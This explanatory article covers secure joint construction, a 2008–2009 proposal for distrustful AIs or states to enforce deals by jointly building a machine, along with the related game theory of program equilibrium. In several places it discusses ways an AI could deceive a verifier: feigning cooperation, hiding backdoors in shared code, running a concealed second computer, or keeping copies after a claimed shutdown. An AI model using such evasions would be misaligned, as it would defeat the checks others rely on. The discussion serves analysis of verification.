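# Secure joint construction: how two parties who distrust each other can build a machine together and verify the program it runs

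## Why parties who distrust each other need a way to bind themselves

Secure joint construction is a proposed way for two parties who distrust each other to make a binding agreement without a court to enforce it. The parties agree on a program, build a new machine to run it while each watches the other, and hand their resources to that machine. They could be people, firms or states, though Tim Freeman and Wei Dai, who worked out the proposal in online discussions in 2008 and 2009, were thinking about advanced artificial intelligences (AIs). The problem it addresses is much older than computers, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of it.

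### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival states, party A and party B, are each deciding whether to scrap a weapon. Scrapping it counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. They choose once, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs below measure how much each outcome is worth to a party, including any shame it would feel or friends it would lose by cheating.

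| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

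Talking beforehand does not help. A and B can each promise to scrap their weapons, but the promises don't change the payoffs, so each still gains more by defecting. B also learns nothing from A's promise, because making it requires no sacrifice and a party that meant to cheat would make it just as readily. The commitment problem is that A would happily give up its power to defect if B did the same, but A has no way to do so that B can see and rely on.

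A more careful promise has the form "I will cooperate if and only if you do". Wei Dai (2009), in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, discussed a version of it from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined facing a "paperclipper", an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and said he would cooperate with it if he expected its cooperation to depend on his own. Wei Dai objected that the paperclipper would want to convince Yudkowsky of this and then defect. In the table above, a successful deception raises the deceiver's payoff from 3 to 5 and leaves the victim with 0. Yudkowsky therefore has to check, which reduces his own payoff. Each party gains 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so neither will accept a check that reduces its payoff by more than 2.

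The usual analysis of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players cannot convince each other of how they will choose, or would have to sacrifice too much to do so. Wei Dai suspected that this assumption is false for some kinds of agent when the stakes are high enough. Secure joint construction is an attempt to show how such agents could convince each other.

Repetition is one of two familiar substitutes for proof. If A and B expect to play many rounds, B can answer a betrayal by defecting in every later round. A would then get 5 once and 1 in each round after that, instead of 3 in every round, so A does at least as well by staying honest as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. If the chance is lower, A again has a reason to betray B. The same is true if the first betrayal would leave B unable to retaliate, which is a real danger when the agreement covers weapons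 or everything a party owns.

The other substitute is reputation. A commenter called saturn, replying to the same post, imagined an opponent with a long public record in which both sides had defected in 87% of games, both had cooperated in 12%, and one had exploited the other in only 1%. Wei Dai did not think this record was reason enough to cooperate, because it does not show why the opponent cooperated. The opponent may really choose by the conditional rule, or it may only want people to think so, and the two would behave differently only in a game whose result stays private. A good record is still some evidence, but it is weakest in the case that matters most, a single deal so large that a party would gain more by cheating than it would lose by ruining its reputation.

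### What a trusted third party changes

People mostly escape the dilemma by bringing in a third party. Suppose A and B sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign, and a court imposes a fine of 3 on anyone who then defects. If B cooperates, A gets 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is now better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 2. Both parties want to sign because the contract raises their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each.

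A and B can also disarm through an escrow agent, someone who holds property for two sides until both have done what they agreed to do. Each delivers their weapon to the agent, who destroys both weapons if both arrive and otherwise returns the one that did, so neither party has to fear being the only one to disarm.

Both arrangements depend on an outsider, the court, which must be able to tell who defected and be strong enough to punish either side. It must also be honest, since a court that can fine A at will can take a bribe from B to do it. Two firms in one country can usually find such a court, but two great powers cannot, because nobody is strong enough to collect the fine from them.

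Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, noticed that there can also be no outsider left to rely on. He imagined minds that can rewrite themselves agreeing in groups to adopt a common goal, while a trusted third party checks that every member has done so. The groups combine into larger groups, but the process may stop when only two remain. Dai asks, "who will act as the trusted third party?" Without one, the two remaining parties have to find a way to bind themselves.

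### Showing the other side your program

Computers seem to offer parties who distrust each other a way to bind themselves. If a machine makes A's choice, A can show B in advance how the machine will choose.

A program is a set of instructions exact enough for a computer to carry out. Source code is the form of a program that programmers write and read, and a compiler is a program that translates source code into the numerical instructions a processor executes. "Machine" here means the physical object, with its chips, memory and wiring. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it, as the payoffs in the table do, and an agent "maximises" the function when it picks the action with the highest expected number. Something is common knowledge between A and B when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If A is satisfied with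 B's program but B does not know this, B may still expect A to defect, and defect first.

The term "source code" fits AIs more loosely than it fits ordinary software. *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* points out that a very capable AI would likely have to show a neural network, a huge array of numbers set by training, and that proving anything about how the network behaves may be computationally infeasible.

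If the code is short and clear, A could use a program that cooperates if B's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If B adopts the same program, and this is common knowledge, both machines cooperate and each party gets 3. Neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other side's program would then defect too and the switcher would get 1. This solves the dilemma, provided that the code each side has read is the code that makes the choice.

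That proviso is hard to meet. If A gives B the text of a program, B can prove that a machine running it would cooperate and still not know what A's machine is running. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a discussion on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence, the original poster asked what could convince one AI that a given text is the code another is running now, and that the other will still be running it later. A contributor called Max H replied that the code a machine executes is a fact about the physical world, which one learns by observation. One might attach instruments to the processor, copy the contents of its memory, and reconstruct the program from the copy. Max H called this a hard and unsolved problem, though not an impossible one in principle.

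Another contributor, PaulK, pointed out that B may be able to confirm from logs and tests that A is running the agreed code, but not that A is running nothing else. To rule out other programs, B would have to know A's total computing power. A could run the cooperative program on one computer in view of B's inspectors while a second, hidden computer controls the weapons.

### Building a machine together

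Secure joint construction avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require inspecting A's and B's existing machines. The parties agree on a program and then build a new machine to run it, called the joint machine or M, with both present at every stage. When M is finished, each party gives it control of the resources the agreement covers, and M acts for both from then on. In the example, A and B would hand their weapons over to M, which would scrap them, and each party would get a payoff of 3. Neither could break the agreement afterwards, because neither would still have the weapons it needed to defect.

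Building a new machine together removes an advantage that A would have if B inspected its existing one. A knows its own buildings, chose its own hardware and had years to hide things, while B's inspectors don't know the site. One commenter in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* contrasted this with two parties watching a third agent being built on neutral ground, where each has equally little control over the surroundings and equally little to fear from spying. Wei Dai had similarly judged in 2008 that checking a new AI during its construction looks much easier than establishing what an existing one is running.

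In the LessWrong thread, a contributor called O O objected that getting both sides to trust the new agent repeats the original problem, because either party might secretly build a second, disloyal agent or fail to shut itself down when the time came. The objection is partly right, since a party that would lie about its code would also tamper with a building site. But B no longer has to understand everything about A. It has to follow one construction project that began on an empty site, and then verify what A gives up at the end. Following the construction looks easier than inspecting a rival. Verifying what A gives up may not be, and both of O O's examples concern that second task.

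### How the proposal came about, 2008–2009

The idea grew out of a question from Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his Crypto++ code library and his 1998 proposal for a digital currency, b-money, which the Bitcoin white paper later cited. On 14 July 2008, under the heading "prove your source code", he asked SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences, how superintelligences could prove their source code to each other. Tim Freeman answered that an AI could consent to be replaced by a new machine whose manufacture both sides had monitored. The old AI would then shut down and leave its resources to the new one.

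Wei Dai sent *trade or merge?* to the list two days after posing his question. He first considered two companies that want to work together. They can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge instead, they avoid some of those costs but add agency costs, which arise because a firm's managers have their own interests and its owners must monitor them. Wei Dai argued that merging looks much better for two AIs. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and transfer everything to it, and they would need to check it only once, while building it. He thought that any society of AIs might merge into a single one for this reason. The argument depends heavily on one check being enough. If the new machine can drift from what the inspectors approved,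 or if they missed something, it will need the perpetual supervision he hoped to avoid, and by then the original parties may no longer exist to provide it.

Another message on voluntary mergers followed in September 2008. In April 2009, Wei Dai quoted Freeman's suggestion in full in the LessWrong post that discussed Yudkowsky's paperclipper. He added that the process seemed to require so many resources that even superintelligences might not use it unless a great deal was at stake, and he asked whether anyone knew of a way that required fewer, ideally one that would also work for humans.

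Wei Dai coined the name "secure joint construction" in July 2009, in the comments on *Freaky Fairness*. That post, by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it, was about a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before it acts. Wei Dai observed that proving one's source code and merging seemed to need the same underlying technology, since in both cases the parties have to watch a machine being built and be sure of what it runs. cousin_it wanted a more rigorous model, simple enough to program in Python that day, and the two continued the discussion in private. On 31 July Wei Dai set out his side of it in a post, *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*, in which the joint machine acts as a court. Later, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he predicted that AIs would coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger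 scale, and gave merging as an example.

These pieces are all short and informal. They assume the parties can monitor a construction site well enough, and give little detail about how.

### What any such scheme has to answer

Two parties who wanted to try it would first have to decide which program M should run. Both prefer 3 each to 1 each, but real agreements rarely have one obvious bargain, and A and B will want different things from a machine that acts for both.

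They would then need to know whether the code does what they agreed on. B's programmers might have added a few lines that do nothing for ten years and then transfer everything to B, and an honest mistake could do as much damage.

Even if the code is sound, the machine might not run it. The compiler might have altered it, or a chip might depart from its published design, and nobody would find either fault by reading the source.

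The last question is whether control has passed to M, which can carry out the bargain only with what it has been given. If A hands over only nine of its ten weapons, or promises to shut down but leaves a copy of itself running elsewhere, then B has disarmed while A has not fully done so, and B gets 0.

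## How the protocol works, and how it relates to proving one's source code

Wei Dai asked how one AI could prove its source code to another, a narrower question than how to enforce an agreement. In response, Tim Freeman suggested a procedure that produces one new machine and binds one party. Secure joint construction changes only the last step of that procedure.

### From one replacement to a merger

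Freeman's procedure, supervised replacement, has four steps:

1. A shows B a program, S, that it is willing to be bound by.
2. A and B set up a manufacturing process that both of them monitor.
3. The process produces a new machine, A', and both parties see that A' runs S.
4. A gives all its resources to A' and shuts down.

A never proves what program it ran before. That program may have been quite different from S, but this no longer matters to B, because the old A has no resources left. B needs to know which program controls the resources now, and B watched that program being installed in the machine.

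How much this helps depends on who moves first. Suppose that in the disarmament game B moves first and A' can see what B did. S could then be the rule "scrap the weapon if B has scrapped its own, and otherwise keep it". B gets 3 by scrapping and 1 by keeping, so B scraps its weapon and A' follows, without B also having to be replaced.

If both sides must act at the same moment, replacing only one party is not enough, because A' cannot make its choice depend on B's move. B then faces the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and does better by defecting whatever A' does. A foresees this and so has no reason to choose a program that cooperates.

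Mutual replacement deals with that case. B goes through the same four steps while A watches the construction of B'. Each new machine then holds what belonged to the party it replaced. Both machines can run the rule that cooperates only with an identical program, and each side has good grounds to believe the other is running it. One party has to go first, which is dangerous unless its new machine withholds cooperation until the other party follows. Wei Dai wrote in July 2009 that two AIs meeting for the first time would each have to rebuild themselves in this way to prove their code to each other.

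Secure joint construction follows Freeman's four steps, except that in the last step B also gives its resources to A' and shuts down, just as A does. A' then acts for both parties, which makes it the joint machine, M. Wei Dai pointed out that nothing else in the process has to change.

| | Supervised replacement | Mutual replacement | Secure joint construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | A' | A' and B' | M |
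| Who chooses the program | A | A for A', B for B' | A and B together |
| Who shuts down | A | A and B | A and B |
| What controls A's resources afterwards | A' | A' | M |
| What controls B's resources afterwards | B | B' | M |

The first and last columns involve almost the same engineering, but they have different consequences for B. In supervised replacement, B only has to know what S is, and can benefit from knowing this even if it dislikes S. In joint construction, S will control everything B owned, so B has to want S to run. A mistake would also do more harm in joint construction. If A has hidden a backdoor in A', B may lose whatever it staked on one deal, but it still has the rest of its resources and can defend itself, whereas B may lose everything if A has hidden a backdoor in M.

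Wei Dai also sketched a toy version of the process for cousin_it, who had asked for something he could program. Each player sends a string to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as its program. Players who send the same string therefore get one joint machine, while different strings produce two machines, as in mutual replacement. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources, and if it does, the machine makes all that player's moves.

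In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B could both send a program that cooperates if both players chose it and transferred their resources, and otherwise defects. If both do, each gets 3. A player who sends a different program, or who keeps its resources, faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. This toy version shows the incentives, but it relies on a trusted third party, because the service always builds exactly what the players ask for. In the real protocol, two parties who distrust each other have to get the same result by watching each other, which is the hard part.

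### Why a new machine should be easier to check

Wei Dai wrote, in a single bracketed sentence, that verifying a new AI during its construction "seems much easier" than verifying an existing one. He gave no argument for this, but it isn't hard to supply one.

Even with almost no assumptions, B would have at least as much evidence about a new machine of the same design as about A's existing machine. B could run the same tests on it and would also have watched its construction. The parties would have to pay to build it, though, and whether verification becomes much easier depends on how much they learn by watching.

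Ideally, both parties learn everything about the machine. If B knows the machine's initial state and every change made since, B knows its present state. B doesn't have to search the finished machine for hidden parts, because nobody had a chance to put any in. This works only if both parties can observe every step, neither can alter what the other sees, and the machine has no history from before they began to watch. A single gap is enough to defeat this, because A could swap a chip during an hour alone with the machine, and B would again have to inspect a machine it doesn't know.

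If M uses a modern processor, the parties can see very little of its construction, whereas they could realistically observe every step if it were made of gears. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, far too small to see, and is made inside sealed equipment, so in practice the parties would have to rely on instruments. They could choose a simpler machine made of larger parts, but it would be slower, and a very capable AI might not fit into it.

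In the LessWrong thread *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, Max H suggested that an AI might fold itself up into a form that runs on a single processor, so that people could inspect it in a box with no network connection. If it refused, the other side could decline to deal with it. A contributor, Kenny, asked what the folded version would reveal about the expanded one. This is a serious problem for ordinary inspection, but supervised replacement partly avoids it because the folded version takes over and the expanded one shuts down. However, A may have to become less capable to become checkable, and it will want the agreement to be worth that loss.

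The thread also covered whether B could monitor a party as clever as itself. O O thought that B could confirm another agent's motives only by fully simulating it, which would take far more computing power than the other agent had. Max H compared the problem to airport security. Checkpoint designers don't have to be cleverer than every smuggler, as long as they make smuggling hard enough that travelling honestly is the better choice. O O replied that a traveller knows roughly how the staff will search and that a failed smuggler only goes to jail, whereas an AI dealing with a rival AI has no idea what the other will do, and a mistake could destroy it.

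The airport comparison fits a building site better than it fits the inspection of a finished mind. At a building site, the parties can decide what may enter, forbid anything they don't understand, and choose a simple design. They don't have that control over a machine that A built years ago. O O's worry is still valid if A is much more capable than B, because A may know ways to tamper that B has never thought of.

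Since neither party can be allowed to alter what the other sees, they have to decide whose instruments to use. If A supplies the cameras and microscopes, A can make them show whatever it likes. If each party brings its own, A has to worry that B's microscope will damage the machine or collect secrets. If they solve this problem and their measurements disagree, they know that something is wrong, but not necessarily who caused it. They can then stop, and if they do so before the hand-over, they lose only the work done so far. A could use false alarms to delay the project forever, but it would gain none of B's resources by doing so.

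The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a new machine has no hidden history. M may be new, but its chips, the tools that made them, and the compiler that translated the program were all made earlier. If A's factories supplied any of these, A regains the head start that building on neutral ground was supposed to remove. The parties could make new tools too, but they would need older tools to do it. At some point they have to accept something that neither of them watched from the beginning, preferably something made before anyone knew what it would be used for.

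A and B could write M's code together from scratch, with both reading every line. In supervised replacement, S may instead be a version of A's own code, developed over years. Watching the installation lets B confirm that the machine contains that code, but not how the code will behave. This limitation is especially serious for neural networks, because comparing two copies is far easier than predicting what either will do.

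Wei Dai's comparison is therefore easier to defend than the protocol as a whole. Checking a machine during construction is probably easier than checking one that a rival has owned for years, but it may still be too hard.

### What the protocol takes for granted

One commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 post objected that beings other than machines might dislike being replaced, that the process would at best be costly, and that great distances might make it impossible. Wei Dai agreed and said he had tried to make clear that the necessary technology was "being assumed into existence". His argument was about what AIs could do if they had it.

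He also assumed that A and B don't mind ceasing to exist. Some AIs may care only about what happens in the world, so a successor with the right program would be as good to them as their own survival. People usually want to be there to enjoy what they bargained for, and a government that dissolved itself to honour a treaty would have to explain this to its citizens. Such parties could continue to exist and hand over only the weapons or money the agreement covers. B would then know what M will do with those resources, but would have no proof of what A will do with everything else.

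The resources must also be transferable. The same commenter mentioned privileges and obligations towards outsiders, which A cannot divide up or carry to the building site. If A is a firm with a bank loan and an operating licence, M can take over A's computers but needs the bank and the regulator to accept it as A's successor. The protocol then depends on outsiders it was meant to make unnecessary.

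The protocol also does not prevent conflict during construction. A and B could be enemies until M is built, and either might attack when it sees that the other has sent its best engineers to the site. A third party, C, may not want A and B to combine and might try to sabotage the machine. Watching each other gives A and B little protection against C.

### Two people and a robot

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, doubted that merging accomplished anything. He argued that two communicating AIs already amount to one process distributed over two places. He asked how two interacting nodes that each control their own resources differ from one distributed node that controls everything, and what anyone gains by calling the same thing one node instead of two.

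Wei Dai answered that the AIs begin on separate nodes with different code, each controlling its own resources, and end on one node, where code they both accepted controls the resources of both. Nesov asked what "control" and "agreed upon" meant in terms of the processes themselves. Wei Dai told him to imagine two people who program a robot together, physically hand it their assets, and die, and asked whether Nesov would also say that they had been a single process all along and that the robot made no difference.

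Suppose A and B are elderly, each owns a chest of gold, and they want to pay for a hospital that will open after their deaths. Each will contribute if the other does. They write a program that pays the builders and then the staff, watch a workshop assemble the robot that will run it, and put both chests inside the robot. A can change its mind and spend its gold on something else while it is alive and holds its chest, but no decision of A's can affect the money once A is dead and the robot has the gold.

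In this sense, A controls the gold if a different decision by A would change what happens to it. Nesov can still correctly describe A, B, the robot and the gold as one process from start to finish. But early in that process A could still run off with its chest, and later it can't, which is the possibility an agreement is meant to remove.

The example is easier than most real cases. A can put gold in the robot, but if A's wealth were land or shares, a court would have to recognise the robot as the owner, and A's heirs might object. It is also easy to confirm that a person has died, whereas an AI that claims to have shut down might still have backup copies. But the robot has to work correctly the first time, because the only two people entitled to correct it will be dead when it runs.

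Nesov also objected that two AIs' agreement to merge doesn't show that merging was their best choice, since they could be wrong. One AI might simply ask the other to do something with its resources, and the other might do it. Judging whether they chose well would require a formal model of what each of them wants, which raises the bargaining problem of how they should divide the gains. Wei Dai conceded that his scheme didn't make bargaining easier. He said he was trying to eliminate courts and had left bargaining as a separate problem, which he assumed the AIs had some way to solve.

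That is a reasonable division of labour, and human law works in much the same way. A court can enforce a contract without a theory of how the two sides should have settled on the price. But enforcement and bargaining affect each other. Suppose A and B can gain 10 by working together, and before they discuss how to divide it, A asks B to monitor the process as A replaces itself with a machine that rejects any offer below 9. If B agrees, it will know that arguing is useless and will have to choose between 1 and nothing. B's best defence is to refuse, because a commitment it cannot verify puts much less pressure on it. Being able to prove one's code can therefore help a party make threats as well as promises, and B should find out what S is before it agrees to monitor anything.

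### One machine or two

The commenter who had brought up the cost of replacement claimed that replacing A and B separately, under supervision, is equivalent in every way to merging them on one computer. Wei Dai made a similar but more careful conjecture that AIs with common knowledge of each other's source code can cooperate in the same ways as AIs that can merge securely. He reasoned that AIs that know each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and that a group of machines running one procedure can be regarded as a single machine in several places. Other contributors soon worked out a proof for simple games.

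Wei Dai preferred to think about the single machine, M, because it is simpler. Two separate machines have to recognise each other, exchange messages and reach the same decision even if some messages get lost, and M avoids these difficulties. If the AIs had some reason to spread M over several computers, he expected them to work out the details themselves. However, the equivalence concerns which agreements are possible, and parties who had to build something would find several differences between one machine and two.

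Distance is the most obvious reason to build two machines, A' and B', instead of the single machine M. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. If M is on Earth and half its resources are on Mars, it may learn of an emergency there 22 minutes late, and its orders will take just as long to arrive. A' and B' could each deal with events nearby and coordinate on the rest. But the parties would have to monitor two construction sites, and B's inspectors would have to travel to A's planet or rely on instruments there.

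Relying on one machine also creates a single point of failure. If a fire destroys M, neither party has a machine left to act for it, whereas a fire that destroys A' leaves B' running. Two machines help less against a programming error, because if both run the same code, both contain the error. Copies of M in different places would reduce the danger from fire, but each would need the same supervision as the original.

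The commenter pictured each replacement as nearly identical to the original, with an added protocol for making commitments it cannot break. Two such machines could keep their separate aims and make one binding deal after another. A merger, by contrast, settles everything in one agreement, so the parties must anticipate more when they write the program. Neither arrangement gives much help to a newcomer, C, who wants to join later, because C wasn't there to watch the construction.

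Another concern is the privacy of A's code. If A' is nearly identical to A, B has to read almost all of A to know what A' will do. B might learn how A plans its defences, or the lowest offer A would accept. Joint construction appears to avoid this, since B needs to read only M's program, which the parties can write for the purpose. But Wei Dai suggested programming M to act exactly as A would if B failed to transfer its resources, and exactly as B would if A failed to. M's program would then have to contain both parties' ways of making decisions, and each party could read the other's. A simpler fallback, such as returning A's resources to A, would reveal much less.

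Software companies face a milder form of this problem. *Verification across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon presentation, explains that in ordinary software checking, the author has to trust the checkers not to leak the code, and the checkers have to trust that the author has shown them the code actually in use. This works well when both belong to the same organisation. Joint construction deals with the second concern, because both parties watch the program being loaded into M, but it does little to prevent leaks. M's program has to state what A wants in enough detail for M to pursue it, and B will have learned all of it even if the deal collapses before the hand-over.

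## Which agreements a jointly built machine can enforce

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) wanted a model he could program because mistakes in informal arguments are hard to notice. He also ruled out testing whether the two programs' source code is identical. He suggested a hard case in which both programs are designed to agree, but neither can establish this by reading the other. Such cases are unavoidable because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text how it will behave.

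Wei Dai answered with the "joint secure construction service", the toy version of the protocol in which players send strings to a trusted builder. The service still compares texts, but only those of the new programs, so A and B can be completely different and unable to understand each other's code, as long as they send the same string.

### The construction service, move by move

The service's rules are short enough that we can check every possible deviation. A machine moves for every player who transferred resources to it, and the other players move for themselves. Let P be the program "cooperate if both players sent P and transferred their resources, and otherwise defect". Suppose player B sends P and transfers. Player A then has four options.

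| What A does | B's machine | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sends P and transfers | cooperates | 3 |
| Sends P and keeps its resources | defects | 1 if A defects, 0 if A cooperates |
| Sends another program and transfers | defects | 1 if that program defects, 0 if it cooperates |
| Sends another program and keeps its resources | defects | 1 if A defects, 0 if A cooperates |

A does best by sending P and transferring, and so does B if A does the same. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. B also runs no risk by transferring, because if A backs out, B's machine defects, as B would have done, and B gets at least 1.

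Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If B keeps its resources and defects, A gets at most 1, whatever A sends. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that if two fixed actions are in equilibrium in the original game, they remain in equilibrium when the players submit programs instead.

So the service makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. It does make talking useful, because once A expects B to send P, A wants to send P as well. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by breaking a promise to cooperate. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar situation in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to choose the same contract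 without talking, but a non-binding conversation is usually enough.

### The merger game and the source-swapping game

In the comments on Wei Dai's July 2009 post, a contributor called Benja defined two games that can be used to compare merging with reading each other's code. Both start from an ordinary game G, in which A and B each choose from a finite list of actions.

In the merger game, G_M, each player submits a joint plan, which fixes what both players do in G, and a fallback, which fixes only what that player does. If A submits (plan_A, fallback_A) and B submits (plan_B, fallback_B), then:

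- if plan_A = plan_B, both players carry out the plan;
- if not, A plays fallback_A and B plays fallback_B.

In the source-swapping game, G_S, each player submits a program that takes the other's program as input and outputs a strategy for G. If the programs are p_A and p_B, A plays p_A(p_B) and B plays p_B(p_A). Every program must halt on every input.

Each program in G_S reacts to the other's text, not to the other's eventual move. This avoids commitments that cannot both be kept. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, but no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

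Benja could convert any equilibrium of G_M into an equilibrium of G_S with the same payoffs, and suspected the reverse was also possible. Benja tried to prove this using the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will ever stop, but got stuck. Slepnev found a shorter argument that uses each player's security level, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1, and the other player can prevent it from getting more by defecting too.

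An outcome can be an equilibrium of G_M exactly when it gives each player at least its security level on average. The same is true of G_S.

**No equilibrium gives a player less than its security level.** Suppose A's expected payoff is below its security level. In G_M, A can submit a plan that B hasn't chosen and set its own fallback to the strategy that guarantees its security level. Both players then use their fallbacks. In G_S, A can submit a program that ignores its input and plays that same strategy. A does better in either game, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

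**Every outcome that gives both players at least their security levels is an equilibrium.** In G_M, both players submit the plan that produces the outcome, and each chooses as its fallback the "minimax" punishment, which is the strategy that makes the other player's best possible result as low as possible. If A submits a different plan, B's punishment gives A no more than its security level, so A gains nothing. If A changes only its fallback, the plans still match and the outcome stays the same. In G_S, both submit a program that plays its part in the plan if the other program has the same text, and otherwise punishes. The same reasoning then applies.

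The proof needs B's punishment to limit A to exactly what A can guarantee itself, and Benja at first objected that it might not. Suppose A hides a weapon in one of two bunkers and B bombs one of them. A gets 1 if the weapon survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the players can use only pure strategies, meaning definite actions, A can guarantee only 0, because B might bomb the bunker A chose. But B's punishment can't limit A to less than 1, because A can see which bunker it will bomb and use the other. An agreement that gives A one half would therefore satisfy the first half of the proof but not the second.

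Mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, close this gap. A can guarantee one half by tossing a coin, and B can hold A to one half by doing the same. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two values are equal in every finite two-player game. Slepnev pointed this out, and Benja, who had considered only pure strategies, agreed.

In G_S, the coin toss has to come after the programs have read each other. If A tosses first and submits a program that names the bunker, B's program will read the name and bomb that bunker. In Kalai and colleagues' model, the devices output only definite actions, so the players have to randomise beforehand. One side's device also can't react to the other side's fallback.

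### Agreements that need a shared coin

Benja then found a difference between the two games. It is easy to see in a game from Kalai and colleagues, where each side either fights for a prize or gives it up.

| | B fights | B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 10, B gets 0 |
| **A gives up** | A gets 0, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each player's security level is 2. The obvious bargain is to toss one coin for the prize, which gives each player 5 on average. The coin must correlate their actions, so that one gives up exactly when the other fights. If they randomise separately with the same probabilities, they sometimes both fight or both give up, so the most each can get on average is 3.125, by fighting five-eighths of the time.

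In Benja's original G_M, a joint plan gave each player a separate strategy and could not express "toss a coin and do one of these two things together". G_S could already do this. A and B submit the same program, each along with a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The program adds the two numbers, divides by n and uses the remainder to select a line from an agreed list of outcomes. If either player picks its number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other picks, so the other can't influence the result.

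Benja proposed letting the joint plan be any probability distribution over pairs of actions. With this change, G_M and G_S can again enforce the same outcomes. Wei Dai agreed to the change because he saw no reason why M couldn't run such a plan.

Suppose A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma and agree to toss a coin to choose between mutual cooperation and "A defects, B cooperates". A gets (3 + 5)/2 = 4 on average, and B gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. They toss the coin by each submitting 0 or 1. If the sum is even, both cooperate, and if it is odd, A defects while B cooperates.

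Wei Dai noticed that the trick seems to require the players to submit at the same time. If B sees A's number first, B can submit the same number, which makes the sum even, and get 3 every time. He thought the programs would need a cryptographic way to produce a random number together. Kalai and colleagues mention one in a footnote. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the result depends on whether the two numbers have the same number of prime factors. Assuming nobody else can factor a player's number, only that player knows how many prime factors it has. Both players reveal their factors afterwards.

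The players also mustn't be able to withdraw once they know the result. If B could defect after seeing that it had lost the toss, it would get 1 instead of 0, even if A defected in response, and its average would rise from 1.5 to 2. M can prevent this if it already holds B's resources at the time of the toss, and it can treat a refusal to reveal the factors as a lost toss.

B has good reason to dislike this agreement, but it is enforceable because 1.5 is more than B's security level of 1. Even a plan with only a one-third chance of mutual cooperation, which would give B 1 on average and A about 4.33, would be an equilibrium. The same plan with the roles reversed, the even split of 3 each, and wasteful plans that leave both with just over 1 would also be equilibria. The machine would enforce any of these equally well, so A and B still have to bargain over which one to submit.

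### What game theorists had already proved

Tennenholtz studied essentially G_S in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), five years before the LessWrong discussion. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs that can read each other. His solution to the prisoner's dilemma was the program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

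Tennenholtz also used minimax punishments to prove a general theorem, but only for plans in which the players randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues calculate that, in a slightly larger version of the fighting game, his method can give the players equal payoffs of at most 3.125 each, though 5 each is possible. Their own theorem covers correlated plans. In their construction, each player submits a coded joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback. If the plans match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines the outcome. This is very nearly G_M with Benja's adding trick built in. The journal received their paper in March 2009 and published it online that September, so the two groups reached almost the same construction within months of each other.

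Results of this kind are called "folk theorems", after a similar result for repeated games that was common knowledge among game theorists before anyone published it. In repeated games, players punish a betrayal in later rounds. Here the program or machine already contains the punishment, so one round is enough.

Comparing program texts is a fragile way to recognise a partner, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra space. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that separately developed AIs may need very different code, and describe a more tolerant program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, and each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a program that always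 defects gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against it, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Other programs look for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot both find such a proof and cooperate, even though each copy's cooperation depends on proving the other's.

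Fragility is less of a problem in joint construction because A and B draft one text together, instead of having to recognise a friendly program written by a stranger. They can correct a stray space before building anything.

### Secrets and additional parties

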